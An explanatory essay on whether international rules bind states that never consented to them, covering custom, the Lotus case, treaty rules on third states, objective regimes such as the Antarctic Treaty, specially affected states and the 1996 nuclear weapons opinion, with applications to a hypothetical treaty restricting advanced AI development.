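# Can international rules bind states that never consented to them?

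## What does a state's consent have to do with international law?

International law is the legal rules that govern relations between states, including rules on borders, diplomacy, trade, shipping, weapons and the use of force. There is no world parliament to pass these rules or world police force to enforce them. Most come from agreements negotiated between states, and the usual explanation for why they bind those states is that the states consented to them.

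That explanation creates a problem when a rule works only if every state keeps it. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) bars all but five of its parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built them, though Israel has never officially confirmed its arsenal. Treaty lawyers call a state that has not joined a given treaty a non-party, or third state. A holdout is a non-party whose absence threatens the treaty's aims. A future treaty restricting advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could also face holdouts, and one or two capable ones might be enough to defeat it. If a state is bound only by rules it has agreed to, those holdouts would break no law by going ahead.

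### Where the rules come from

To find out whether a rule exists, international lawyers trace it to a "source", meaning a recognised way of making law. Crawford, in *Sources of International Law*, adds that these sources are scattered, which reflects how decentralised the law-making is. The standard list is in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. It consists of treaties, custom and general principles of law, with court decisions and the writings of leading scholars as aids for working out what the rules are. The list was drafted in 1920 for the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice (International Court of Justice, 2019). Formally it applies only to the ICJ, but governments and arbitrators use it too.

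Consent is clearest in treaties. Under Article 38, the ICJ applies treaty rules "expressly recognized by the contesting states". *The ethics of state consent to international law* (Pavel, 2025) describes several points at which a state can refuse to be bound. Delegations negotiate a text and usually adopt it by consensus. Their signatures do not normally bind the state, which must still ratify the treaty under its own domestic procedure; the United States signed the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court but never ratified it. A ratifying state may enter a reservation, which excludes particular provisions for that state, so long as the reservation is compatible with the treaty's purpose. It may later withdraw, as Burundi and the Philippines did from the same court. Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties adds that a treaty creates neither obligations nor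 rights for a third state without its consent.

General principles of law depend least on consent. National legal systems share these principles, and international judges borrow them to fill gaps. One example is the principle that a final judgment settles the matter between the parties. States never sign up to these principles internationally. At most, they have already accepted them at home. Article 38 describes them as principles "recognized by civilized nations", wording from a time when much of Asia and Africa was under colonial rule. Lawyers now read it as covering all nations.

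Custom lies in between, and it matters most for outsiders, because it can bind a state that has signed nothing.

### The two elements of custom

Customary international law consists of unwritten rules formed by practices that states generally follow because they accept them as law. For example, governments regularly roll out a red carpet for visiting heads of state and refrain from putting them on trial. The carpet is only a courtesy, since no government believes that omitting it would break the law. Immunity from trial is a customary rule, and a host that prosecuted a serving head of state would face a protest that it had violated the visitor's legal immunity.

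The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that works for the UN General Assembly, set out how to identify custom in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). It says a customary rule needs both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the acceptance by states that the practice is legally required or permitted. Whoever asserts the rule must find evidence for each separately. The Commission gives the red carpet as an example of a practice that is mere usage because states don't regard it as a matter of law. A legal conviction that states don't put into practice is only an aspiration, however many governments voice it.

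The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent. Some time has to pass, since the Commission rejects "instant custom", but it sets no minimum. Practice also includes words, such as diplomatic protests, and inaction, if it is deliberate. That condition matters for prohibitions. Most states do not build nuclear weapons, but that fact alone does not show whether they feel a legal duty, lack the means, or see no use for them.

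Customary law requires less consent from each state than a treaty does. Under the United Nations commentary, a customary rule needs broad and representative acceptance with little or no objection, but not every state has to take part or agree. Silence can count as acceptance if a state knew of a practice, had time to respond, and had reason to. A government can therefore come under a customary duty because it said nothing while other states were shaping the rule. Once the rule exists, it binds all states, with a narrow exception for the persistent objector, a state that clearly opposed the rule while it was forming and has kept opposing it. Custom rests on the consent of states in general, so a particular state may be bound by a rule it never agreed to.

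### The *Lotus* case and the consent-based view

The most quoted statement of the consent-based view comes from a case about a collision between two ships. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and the captain of the *Boz-Kourt*. A Turkish criminal court convicted both men. France protested that only French courts could try a French officer for what he did aboard a French ship, and the two governments agreed to put the question to the Permanent Court of International Justice.

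France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law giving its courts jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it needed no such rule, so long as none forbade the prosecution. In September 1927 the Court sided with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will", as expressed in treaties or generally accepted usages, so a court cannot presume restrictions on their independence. Under what lawyers call the *Lotus* principle, a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit, and whoever claims that a prohibition exists must prove it. This gives a state that has not joined a treaty on weapons or AI a strong opening position, since its opponents must prove a rule against it from some source other than the treaty.

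France argued that criminal prosecutions after collisions had in practice taken place only in the courts of the ship's own state, and that this amounted to tacit consent to a rule. The Court answered that even if the facts were right, they showed only that other states had often abstained from prosecuting. This would prove a custom only if those states had abstained because they felt a duty to. There was also evidence that states recognized no such duty, since France and Germany had not protested when Italian and Belgian courts tried such cases. The Court was applying the two-element test decades before the Commission wrote it down.

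The judgment supports less than the slogan drawn from it. The judges split evenly and the President, Max Huber, decided the case with his casting vote, although one of the dissenters, Judge Moore, objected only on a narrow point about the Turkish penal code. The passage on free will refers to usages "generally accepted", not accepted by each state. The Court also limited the freedom it described by holding that no state may exercise its power on another's territory without a permissive rule. That limit also protects a state that has not consented to a rule, because it stops other states from sending their own inspectors or police across its border. States later changed the outcome for collisions by treaty. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the accused's own state may prosecute.

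Judge Loder, a former President of the Court, dissented on the principle itself. He took Turkey's position to be that a state may do anything treaty or custom does not forbid, and he thought this contrary to the spirit of international law. In his view the law rested on a general consensus among states, which develops with the views of a considerable majority of them, so a single state's will counts for much less. Opinion has since moved some way towards him. Besson, in *Consenting to International Law*, traces the free-will reading to an old analogy between states and private persons who sign contracts, and reports that most scholars now regard it as a relic. She also notes that lawyers still routinely describe treaty obligations, other obligations, and the jurisdiction of international courts as "based" on consent.

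The view that every rule binds only because states consented to it also faces a logical difficulty. Something must make consent binding, and something must settle which acts count as consent, such as a signature or a ratification, a minister's promise or a clerk's. If those are rules too, they need consent of their own, and so on without end. Pavel takes this point from the legal scholar Wouter Werner and concludes that consent can bind states only against a background of rules that no state is free to decline. A defender of the consent-based view can reply that states accepted the background rules by acting on them over centuries. That is a fair answer for France or Britain, but a poor one for a state that did not exist at the time.

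### States that arrive late

Most of today's states are in that position. Nearly eighty became independent in the late 1950s and early 1960s, according to *Separate Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*. Under the clean slate principle it describes, a new state should not generally have treaty obligations that it has not expressly agreed to after statehood. There are exceptions, notably for boundaries, but the principle fits the consent-based view well enough.

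On the prevailing view, customary international law binds new states from their first day. A state that gained independence in 1960 therefore owed foreign diplomats immunity and foreign ships free passage on the high seas, though its people had been colonial subjects when those rules took shape. It could not become a persistent objector to them, because that requires opposing a rule while it forms. It could press for a different rule, as many new states did, for instance over how much compensation a government owes when it nationalises foreign property. The old rule remained binding until enough other states accepted the change.

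It is more accurate to say that general custom binds new states because states in general accept that it does than because each new state consented. Defenders of consent argue that a new state tacitly accepts existing law by claiming statehood and asking others to recognise it. New states did rely on existing custom at once, above all on the rules that protected their territory and barred outside interference, and it would be odd to claim those rules while rejecting the rest. But consent ordinarily implies that one could have refused, and a people leaving colonial rule had no other international system to join and could not choose the terms of its statehood. If seeking independence counts as agreeing to every existing customary rule, "consent" no longer describes a choice. On the general acceptance account, a state's lack of consent does not by itself show that a rule doesn't bind it. One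 also has to ask what kind of rule it is and how it came about.

### Legal force, enforcement and legitimacy

When a state refuses a rule, people tend to confuse three questions: whether the rule legally binds the state, whether anyone can make the state comply, and whether it would be right to impose the rule. Any combination of answers is possible.

In the 1980s the ICJ held that the United States had broken customary law in its campaign against Nicaragua. The United States had ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction during the case, and after the judgment it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The legal obligation existed without the means to enforce it. States also face pressure when they have no legal obligation. For example, states that control the supply of advanced computer chips might refuse to sell them to a government that has broken no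 rule, and this might change its conduct more than a judgment would.

Legitimacy, the moral right to make rules for others, is separate from legal validity. Much of the law that colonial powers made among themselves was valid by the standards of its day, but few people would now defend their right to make it for the peoples it affected. Conversely, a rule against some grave danger might be fully justified before any source of law supports it. The two questions are also separate in domestic law. A taxpayer who voted against a tax still owes it, but that alone does not settle whether the tax is fair. Besson observes that domestic legal theory no longer treats consent as the test of a law's validity or the justification for its authority, and that most recent writers on international law have moved the same way. Moral theories of consent differ on whether it still has special moral weight between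 states, as a protection for weak ones against strong ones.

A rule might bind an unwilling state in several ways. A treaty binds its parties and affects other states mainly indirectly or when they later accept it. Custom can bind states that took no part in forming it. Peremptory norms are rules that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no exception. UN Security Council decisions bind UN members because those states accepted the UN Charter in advance.

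## Can a treaty bind a state that never joined it?

Under treaty law, a treaty can bind a state that never joined it only if that state agrees. The rules are in Articles 34 to 38 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Some lawyers claim an exception for objective regimes, which are arrangements that some states create for a place, a waterway or an institution and that are said to hold for all states.

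### The general rule

Lawyers often sum up Article 34 in the Latin maxim *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*, which means that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, a chapter in a commentary on the Convention, presents this as the counterpart of the duty to keep treaties. A state must keep its own promises but need not keep those that other states made among themselves. The chapter adds that the rule is not absolute.

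The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) gathers the older cases behind the rule that a treaty cannot bind an outside state without its consent. In one, the United States claimed the island of Palmas, off the Philippines, because Spain had ceded the Philippines to it by treaty in 1898. The arbitrator, Max Huber, ruled in 1928 that no treaty between Spain and another power could dispose of the Netherlands' rights. The rule can also prevent an outsider from relying on a treaty. When Mexico disputed France's title to Clipperton Island, it argued that France had not given the notice that the 1885 Act of Berlin required for new occupations. The arbitrator held that Mexico could not rely on the Act because it had not signed it.

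The Commission's members all agreed that a treaty never creates obligations for a non-party state "by its own force alone", but they disagreed about whether a treaty can give such a state rights without that state's acceptance.

### Accepting obligations and receiving rights

A state can take on a treaty obligation without joining the treaty. Under Article 35, the parties must intend the provision to create the obligation, and the outside state must expressly accept the obligation in writing. Silence is therefore not enough, nor is conduct that happens to match the treaty. The Commission's draft required express acceptance, and the conference added that it must be in writing. In the Commission's view, the obligation rests on a second agreement between the outside state and the parties, alongside the treaty.

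The *Free Zones* case (1932) shows how closely judges examine such an acceptance. After Napoleon's defeat, the European powers had set the customs line back from the frontier around Geneva so that the city could trade freely with Gex and Upper Savoy. After the First World War, France wanted its customs posts on the frontier itself. It argued that Article 435 of the Treaty of Versailles had abolished the old arrangements by recording that they no longer suited present conditions. Switzerland was not a party to the treaty, but it had seen the article in advance and replied, in a note of 5 May 1919, that it could "acquiesce" on certain conditions. One condition was that its reply not be taken as agreement to abolish the zones. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Article 435 bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it. Because Switzerland had not agreed to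 abolish the zones, France had to move its customs line back.

Under Article 37, a non-party that has accepted an obligation can drop it only with the parties' consent, unless they had all agreed otherwise. A non-party can therefore be less free to end its obligations than a party. For example, a party to the NPT may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A non-party that accepted the same obligations in a letter with no exit clause could not count on having that right.

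The Commission did leave room for one kind of imposed obligation, which Article 75 of the Convention preserves. The victors in a war may impose treaty terms on an aggressor state if they act in accordance with the UN Charter. This exception would not cover a state that merely declined to sign a treaty.

A treaty can give an outsider rights more easily than obligations. Under Article 36 the parties must intend to give the outsider a right, and its assent is presumed unless there is some sign to the contrary. If the parties open a canal to ships of all nations, for example, another state can send a ship without first accepting the right in writing. Lawyers disagree about why this works. Some think the treaty itself creates the right, which the outsider may refuse, while others think the treaty only makes an offer, which the outsider accepts by using the right. The Permanent Court remarked in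 *Free Zones* that states can create an actual right for a third state, though judges should not lightly presume that they meant to. The remark carries limited weight, because three judges dissented from it and the Court had already found that Switzerland was itself a party to the arrangement for Gex. The Commission concluded that the two theories would rarely lead to different results and drafted the article to fit both.

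If a treaty gives outside states a right, such as passage through a canal, a state that uses that right must also comply with the conditions attached to it, including the canal's navigation rules. A state can therefore come under treaty conditions without having signed the treaty, but it can avoid them by not using the canal.

Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not prevent a treaty rule from binding non-parties as customary international law. The International Law Commission's examples include the Hague Conventions on land warfare and the neutral status of Switzerland. The Commission insisted that the non-party's obligation comes from custom and that the treaty itself still has no legal effect on it. Anyone invoking the rule against a non-party must therefore prove general practice and *opinio juris*, and a long list of ratifications does not by itself prove either.

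### Treaties said to hold for everyone

Supporters of objective regimes begin with the Aaland Islands, which lie in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland. In 1856, after the Crimean War, Russia held the islands and promised Britain and France not to fortify them. Sweden, which had most to fear from guns there, was not a party to the agreement. Finland took over the islands when it left the Russian Empire in 1917, and Sweden disputed its title. In 1920 three jurists asked by the League of Nations, Huber among them, reported that the promise still held. They wrote that the powers had tried since 1815 to create "true objective law", with effects beyond the states that signed. On this reasoning Sweden could insist that the islands stay unfortified, and any state that held them had to comply.

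The report is weaker support for binding outsiders than it first appears. Sweden gained a right, which Article 36 would now allow. Finland came under an obligation it had never accepted, but it did so as the new holder of the islands. Under a similar rule in a 1978 convention on state succession, certain treaty restrictions on the use of territory stay with the land when it changes hands, much as a neighbour's right of way remains when a house is sold. This does not show that other states can create obligations over a state's territory by making a treaty without it.

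The second case concerns the Kiel Canal, which links the North Sea and the Baltic through Germany. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep it open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. In March 1921 Germany, citing its neutrality in the war between Poland and Russia, turned away the *Wimbledon*, a British steamer carrying munitions to Poland. The Permanent Court ruled against Germany in 1923. It said the canal had become an international waterway "for the benefit of all nations of the world". Supporters of objective regimes quote that phrase, but Germany and the states that sued it were all parties to the Treaty of Versailles. The judgment therefore helps show what a state can give up by treaty, but it does not directly address whether a treaty can bind a state that never joined it. Huber and the Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti dissented because they thought the treaty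 left Germany its rights as a neutral.

In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice concluded that the UN could bring a claim against a state that had not joined it. In September 1948, members of a Zionist armed group killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN, which is not a state, could bring an international claim for such an injury. Israel was not yet a member, so the UN Charter did not bind it. The Court reasoned that fifty states, "the vast majority" of the international community, had the power to create an entity with "objective international personality", which non-members also had to recognize. The judges were unanimous on the UN's capacity to claim in its own right, according to Liang's *Notes on Legal Questions Concerning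 the United Nations*. Israel joined the UN a month after the opinion and paid compensation in 1950.

The Reparation for Injuries opinion is the strongest authority for an objective regime, because the Court did not ask whether Israel had recognised the UN's legal personality. But the Court gave almost no reasons why fifty states could create a legal person that all states must accept, and it did not say whether forty or thirty would have been enough. The opinion also concerns only who may bring a claim. Israel had to accept the UN as a claimant, but this did not bind it to the UN Charter. The obligation to protect a UN envoy, and to make amends for failing to, had to come from general international law.

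Article 2(6) of the Charter appears to go further, directing the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles as far as peace and security require. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen read this as a claim to bind non-members, which would have broken with the general rule. The more cautious reading is that it only instructs the UN and its members how to treat non-members, because it assigns the task to "the Organization". Switzerland, which did not join until 2002, took the cautious view. When the Security Council ordered sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s, the Swiss government denied that they bound it and limited its trade by its own decision. Nearly every state now belongs to the UN, so the dispute has little practical importance.

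### Waldock's proposal

In 1964 Sir Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the law of treaties for the Commission, proposed an article on objective regimes. It covered treaties whose parties intended to create general obligations and rights, in the general interest, for a particular region, state, territory, waterway, or area of sea, seabed or airspace. Any state with territorial competence over the subject had to be a party or to have consented. A non-party would have to observe the regime if it accepted it, expressly or by implication, or if it failed to object within a set number of years after the treaty's registration with the UN.

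So even this proposal would not have bound an outside state that objected before the deadline. It would have treated silence past that point as consent, which would have heavily burdened a small foreign ministry trying to keep track of every registered treaty.

Several members still feared that the article would endorse government by the great powers, according to the Commission du droit international's *Compte rendu analytique de la 739e séance* (1964), the French record of the meeting on 5 June. Abdullah El-Erian of Egypt reserved his position on Waldock's treatment of the 1888 convention on the Suez Canal, eight years after Britain and France had invaded Egypt over the canal. He agreed with Taslim Elias of Nigeria that the Commission should delete the article. Alfred Verdross of Austria spoke in favour of the article.

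The Commission dropped a proposed special rule for treaties that hold for all states. According to the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, the rule was unlikely to win general acceptance, and Article 36 and custom already went as far as was then possible. The members who opposed the rule did not deny that some treaties had come to hold for all states, but they thought this happened because states outside a treaty had accepted the rights it offered, or because a custom had grown up around it.

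Rozakis (1975), in *Treaties and Third States*, links the dispute to the politics of the time. Many Western scholars wanted to free international law from a strict requirement of consent, while the socialist countries and the newly independent states held to that requirement more firmly. Their caution made sense, since European powers had written the treaties covering most of the canals and islands in question.

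Scholars who reject the special category usually explain the same cases by acquiescence, meaning that a state loses the right to object if it stays silent when it should have spoken. The book chapter *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* argues instead that such treaties can affect third states even when their rules are not custom, though outsiders never gain the same status as parties. The difference matters most to a government that objects from the start. If acquiescence is the basis, a prompt protest is a complete defence. If custom is the basis, the protest helps only if the state qualifies as a persistent objector. If the treaty has effect by itself, the protest makes no difference, but the Commission found no general support for that position.

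### Antarctica

Members of the Commission who wanted a special rule gave the Antarctic Treaty as a recent example. Twelve countries signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it took effect in 1961. They agreed to use the continent only for peaceful purposes, ban military manoeuvres and nuclear explosions there, and open their stations to one another's inspectors. Seven of the signatories claimed territory, and some of the claims overlapped. Article IV protected the position of every side, including that of states that recognised no claims and that of the United States and Russia, which each maintain a "basis of claim" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023).

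Under Article X of the Antarctic Treaty, each party undertakes to make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, so that no one acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes. "No one" includes non-parties, but the obligation falls only on the parties. They promise to put lawful pressure on non-parties, but the article does not declare non-parties bound by the treaty.

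In the 1990s, ships flying the flags of states outside the 1980 convention on protecting Antarctic marine life took large catches of toothfish in the Southern Ocean. In 2000, the convention's members began requiring catch documents for the toothfish they imported, and they let non-parties take part in the scheme. In effect, the members used control over their own markets to influence states that the convention did not bind.

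The political challenge came from states that objected to who governed Antarctica. India had tried to put the continent on the General Assembly's agenda in the 1950s, before the treaty existed. Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda succeeded in 1983. They complained that a small group of mostly rich states was running a continent that belonged to everyone and was negotiating over its minerals. Malaysia wanted a UN arrangement similar to the deep-seabed regime that states had just negotiated. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a study, and the item returned to the agenda year after year. From 1985 the treaty parties mostly refused to take part in the votes. Apartheid South Africa's membership in the treaty made their position harder to defend.

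India had changed sides by then. It sent its first expedition in the southern summer of 1981–82 as a non-party. It joined the treaty in August 1983 and within weeks became a consultative party, entitled to take part in decisions. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty explains that, under Article IX, a state that joins later earns this standing by "conducting substantial research activity" in Antarctica. Consultative parties decide by consensus, so India gained a veto while they were negotiating over minerals, which was a good reason to join for a state that had objected to being shut out.

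Pakistan took longer to join. It supported the challenge in the General Assembly, sent an expedition in 1990–91 and became a party in 2012, a few months after Malaysia. By then the treaty parties had changed the rules that critics disliked most. In 1991 they agreed to ban mining, after Australia and France had refused to support a minerals convention. The General Assembly had called for such a ban two years earlier, though opposition among the parties themselves probably had more influence.

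All this looks much more like persuasion than legal compulsion. If the treaty had already bound India in 1982, joining would have changed little about India's obligations, and the parties would have had less reason to offer it a say. The Indian expedition did not test whether the treaty bound India, because the expedition was scientific, which the treaty allows. The case that outsiders were bound is stronger for the ban on military use. Malaysia and its allies attacked the treaty parties' exclusivity and secrecy, but they did not claim a right to build a naval base. After decades without a contrary claim, the ban may well have become customary law. But few outsiders have had either the means or a reason to send troops to Antarctica, so the fact that they haven't is weak evidence of a custom.

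According to the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat, 46 countries have joined the treaty since 1959, bringing the total to 58 parties, 29 of them consultative. About 135 UN members have not joined, and most of them have never made clear whether they regard the treaty as binding on them.

### Could a restriction on AI be an objective regime?

The cases suggest three conditions for an objective regime: the treaty concerns a defined place or institution, the states with special competence over it take part, and other states generally acquiesce. A treaty limiting the development of advanced AI would have trouble meeting each of them.

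Such a treaty would regulate conduct, such as training a model above a certain size or running it without safeguards. That conduct takes place in data centres, each of which is on some state's territory. If a holdout builds one at home, the holdout has territorial competence over it, and Waldock's draft would have required the holdout's consent before any regime could exist over that site. The doctrine developed around places that a treaty's parties controlled or that no state clearly owned, and here it would protect the state that the treaty was meant to restrain.

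States could set up a jointly run computing centre, with one government hosting it and accepting permanent international rules for the site. Those rules could well bind later owners of the site and outsiders who wanted to use it, but they would not apply to a laboratory in another country.

It is easier for a treaty to create an institution with legal standing towards non-members than to impose duties on them. If most of the world's states founded an AI agency, the International Court of Justice's Reparation opinion would support its legal personality towards non-members too. The agency could bring a claim if a non-member's agents killed one of its inspectors. It could not demand entry to a non-member's data centres, because legal personality would give it no authority over states that never granted it any. If only a dozen states with advanced chip industries founded the agency, even its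 personality towards non-members would be open to doubt, since the Court relied on the size and breadth of the UN's membership.

Those dozen states might still have considerable influence because they have jurisdiction over their own factories and exports. They could refuse supplies to an outsider, much as the Antarctic fishing states used their markets. They could also offer access to chips or safety research on conditions. An outsider that accepted the offer as a right under Article 36 would have to meet those conditions. Neither method relies on the idea of an objective regime, and a holdout with its own supplies could ignore both.

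The last condition is acquiescence, and many governments without large AI industries might well stay silent. Their silence could matter later if developers moved to their territory to escape the treaty. Waldock's rule would have bound them after several years without protest, but Article 35 of the Vienna Convention requires written acceptance, so the treaty's supporters would have to argue that the restriction had become custom. A state already building advanced systems would be unlikely to stay silent. It could send a note of protest on the day the treaty opened for signature, which would have prevented even Waldock's article from binding it.

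## Whose practice counts when a customary rule forms?

A treaty rule can bind a state that never joined the treaty if the rule has become custom. The ICJ accepted this in 1969, but said that the supporting practice must include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". It did not say how to identify those states, and lawyers still disagree. The disagreement would matter a lot if most countries accepted a limit on AI development but the countries that develop AI did not.

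### The North Sea cases

The International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* concerned how West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands should divide the seabed off their coasts. A coastal state has exclusive rights to the oil, gas and minerals of its continental shelf, the underwater extension of its land. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted boundaries that followed equidistance lines, where every point is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. The German coast curves inward between its neighbours', so two such lines would meet in front of it and leave Germany a small wedge of seabed.

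The equidistance rule came from Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf. It applied where neighbours had not agreed on a boundary and no "special circumstances" justified a different one. West Germany had signed the Convention but never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands conceded that the Convention did not bind Germany as a treaty, but they argued that Germany had accepted its rules by conduct. Germany had signed without reservation, had once announced that it would ratify, and had cited the Convention to support its own claims. The Court asked why Germany had not ratified if it meant to accept the rules. Its conduct could bind it only if it had clearly and consistently accepted the rule and its neighbours had been harmed by relying on that. The Court found no evidence of this.

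The other argument was that equidistance had become custom. The International Law Commission (2018) lists three ways a treaty rule can match a customary one in Conclusion 11. The treaty may write down an existing custom. It may give definite form to an emerging one, which lawyers call crystallization. Or states may start to follow the treaty rule as general law after the treaty is made.

The first two possibilities failed because of the equidistance rule's origins. The International Court of Justice (1969) recounted that the Commission took the rule from a committee of map-making experts in 1953 and proposed it "with considerable hesitation". The Convention also allowed reservations to Article 6, though not to the articles setting out a coastal state's basic rights. No state can opt out of general custom at will, so the Court inferred that the negotiators had not regarded Article 6 as custom.

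The rule might still have become custom after 1958. In paragraphs 70 to 74 the Court explained what this would require. It called the process "perfectly possible" but warned against concluding lightly that it had happened.

First, the provision must be able to work as a general rule of law, or have what the Court called a "norm-creating character". Article 6 was doubtful on this point. It required neighbouring states to agree on a boundary, with equidistance only as a fallback. Nobody had settled what counted as special circumstances, and states were free to make reservations to it.

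The Court then looked at how many states had joined. It said that very widespread and representative participation in a treaty might be enough by itself, even after a short time, provided that the participants included specially affected states. Thirty-nine states had joined the Convention, which the Court thought respectable but hardly sufficient. *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom* (Heller, 2018) gives figures in its notes that help to show why. Judge Lachs, dissenting, counted 130 states, 26 of them land-locked. At least seven of the Convention's parties were land-locked too, so fewer than a third of the 104 coastal states had joined. The Court accepted that a state might fail to ratify for reasons other than disapproval, but it refused to count that failure as approval.

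The last requirement is that state practice, including that of specially affected states, be "both extensive and virtually uniform" and show a general recognition that a legal rule is involved. A new custom can form in a short period, but practice within that period must still meet this requirement.

Denmark and the Netherlands could point to some fifteen boundaries that followed equidistance. More than half the states concerned were or soon became parties to the Convention, so they were presumably applying the treaty. The rest might have chosen the method for convenience, since any competent cartographer can draw the line. The Court said there was "not a shred of evidence" that they believed custom required it. Almost all the examples also involved coasts that face each other, where the line divides the seabed evenly, rather than neighbours on the same coast. The Court held by eleven votes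 to six that equidistance did not bind Germany. It told the three governments to negotiate on equitable principles, and in 1971 they agreed on boundaries that gave Germany a larger area reaching to the middle of the North Sea.

### Which states are specially affected?

The North Sea Continental Shelf judgment mentions "specially affected" states only briefly, and Germany would probably have won without the phrase, because the practice was thin and showed no sense of legal duty. Lawyers have since built a doctrine on it, but they disagree about which states qualify and what follows if those states oppose a rule. On the mildest view, practice that leaves them out is not representative. Others would give their practice extra weight, and the strongest view gives them a veto.

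Two judges applied the idea in 1974, when Britain and West Germany challenged Iceland's fifty-mile fishing zone. According to Heller, Judge Petrén thought that protests from the states whose fishing such zones threatened were enough to prevent a customary rule allowing them. According to Sulaiman's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* (2025), Judge de Castro treated Iceland as specially affected because its economy depended almost entirely on fish. The two judges thus found specially affected states on opposite sides of the dispute. The law moved in Iceland's direction once the protesting states dropped their objections. Within a few years, Britain and other countries with distant fishing fleets claimed 200-mile zones of their own, and in 1985 the ICJ recognised such zones as part of customary law.

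The United States has used the doctrine mainly in disputes about the law of war. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of customary rules for armed conflict. Two years later the senior lawyers of the State and Defense Departments complained that it gave states with little experience of war the same weight as states that had fought often or had developed detailed military doctrine. The legal scholar Theodor Meron had made a similar argument in 1996. He rejected the view that all states play an equal role in forming this law whatever their military power. He named nuclear powers and other major military powers as specially affected, along with occupying and occupied states, because of their record of practice and policy. He also considered factors other than military power, and thought that neutral Switzerland had more to teach about the customary law of neutrality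 than states not committed to neutrality.

The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* (2015) goes further. Heller reads it to mean that opposition from even one specially affected state might stop a rule from becoming custom. He also notes that the manual allows occupied states to qualify as specially affected, and these could include weak states.

Governments were far from agreeing on the role of specially affected states. Conclusion 8 of the International Law Commission requires a general practice to be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent" and does not mention these states. In the government comments in the Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), the United States, Israel and the Netherlands asked the Commission to add specially affected states to the text. Israel and the Netherlands wanted the practice of such states to be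 indispensable and to carry more weight than that of other states. China also wanted more emphasis on specially affected states, but said that any country, big or small, rich or poor, might qualify if it had a concrete interest in a rule and actual influence over its formation.

The Commission left the conclusion unchanged and put its answer in the commentary. In the United Nations version of the commentary, the participation of specially affected states is an "indispensable factor" in deciding whether practice is general. The Commission defines them as the states most involved in an activity or most likely to be concerned with the rule, and adds that the term does not refer to their relative power. Its example is foreign investment, where it says one must look at both the states that export capital and those that receive it. In the Commission's 2018 debate, the Czech member, Šturma, gave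 the example of land-locked states and rules on access to the sea. The commentary doesn't specify whether the opposition of specially affected states always defeats a rule.

Heller concludes that the doctrine of specially affected states, applied consistently, would give states in the Global South significant power over the making of custom. Having a large army or economy does not by itself mean that a given rule affects a state more than others. He distinguishes direct from indirect effects and considers whether some matters affect all states without specially affecting any.

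Sulaiman wants poorer states to use the "specially affected" doctrine deliberately. The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni sees it as a tool that lets rich countries nominate themselves as the ones whose practice counts. Sulaiman replies that the phrase came from the Court in 1969, not from a demand by powerful states. He points to the African Union's argument, in the ICJ proceedings on the Chagos Archipelago, that former colonies were specially affected by rules on decolonisation. Pakistan made a similar argument about vulnerable states in the recent climate proceedings. So far these are only arguments by the states concerned. The Court's climate opinion used the phrase "specially affected", but about the remedies open to injured states, which is a separate question. Sulaiman calls the development incomplete.

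### Nuclear deterrence and the 1996 opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the ICJ whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. States that favoured a ban argued that custom already prohibited their use. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the Assembly had repeatedly declared their use unlawful, starting with a resolution in 1961. Nuclear-armed states and some of their allies replied that the occasion to use the weapons had not arisen and that they had always kept the option of using them.

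The United States also relied on the specially affected states doctrine, telling the Court that custom could not form over the objection of the nuclear-weapon states, "the states whose interests are most specially affected". The United Kingdom also stressed the position of states with such weapons stationed on their territory, which enlarged the group of relevant objectors.

In its July 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held by eleven votes to three that neither custom nor treaty law contained a comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons. States were profoundly divided over whether decades of non-use expressed a legal duty, so the Court could not find *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required. The UN General Assembly's resolutions did not establish it either, because many states had voted against them or abstained.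 The 1961 resolution, for example, passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions.

The Court then considered deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. It saw the beginnings of a legal conviction against nuclear weapons, but "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence" stood in the way of a customary ban. Vice-President Schwebel, the American judge, argued more bluntly in his dissent that one could find a total ban only by ignoring some fifty years in which states had made and deployed nuclear weapons, which implied a threat to use them.

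The Court never said that the nuclear powers were specially affected. According to Heller, its remark on deterrence may allude to the American and British argument, but nobody can be certain. Even if it does, in Heller's view, the remark leaves open whether the nuclear powers' opposition would always defeat a rule. The ordinary requirement of consistent practice is enough to explain the result, since the opponents included several nuclear powers and many allies that relied on their protection.

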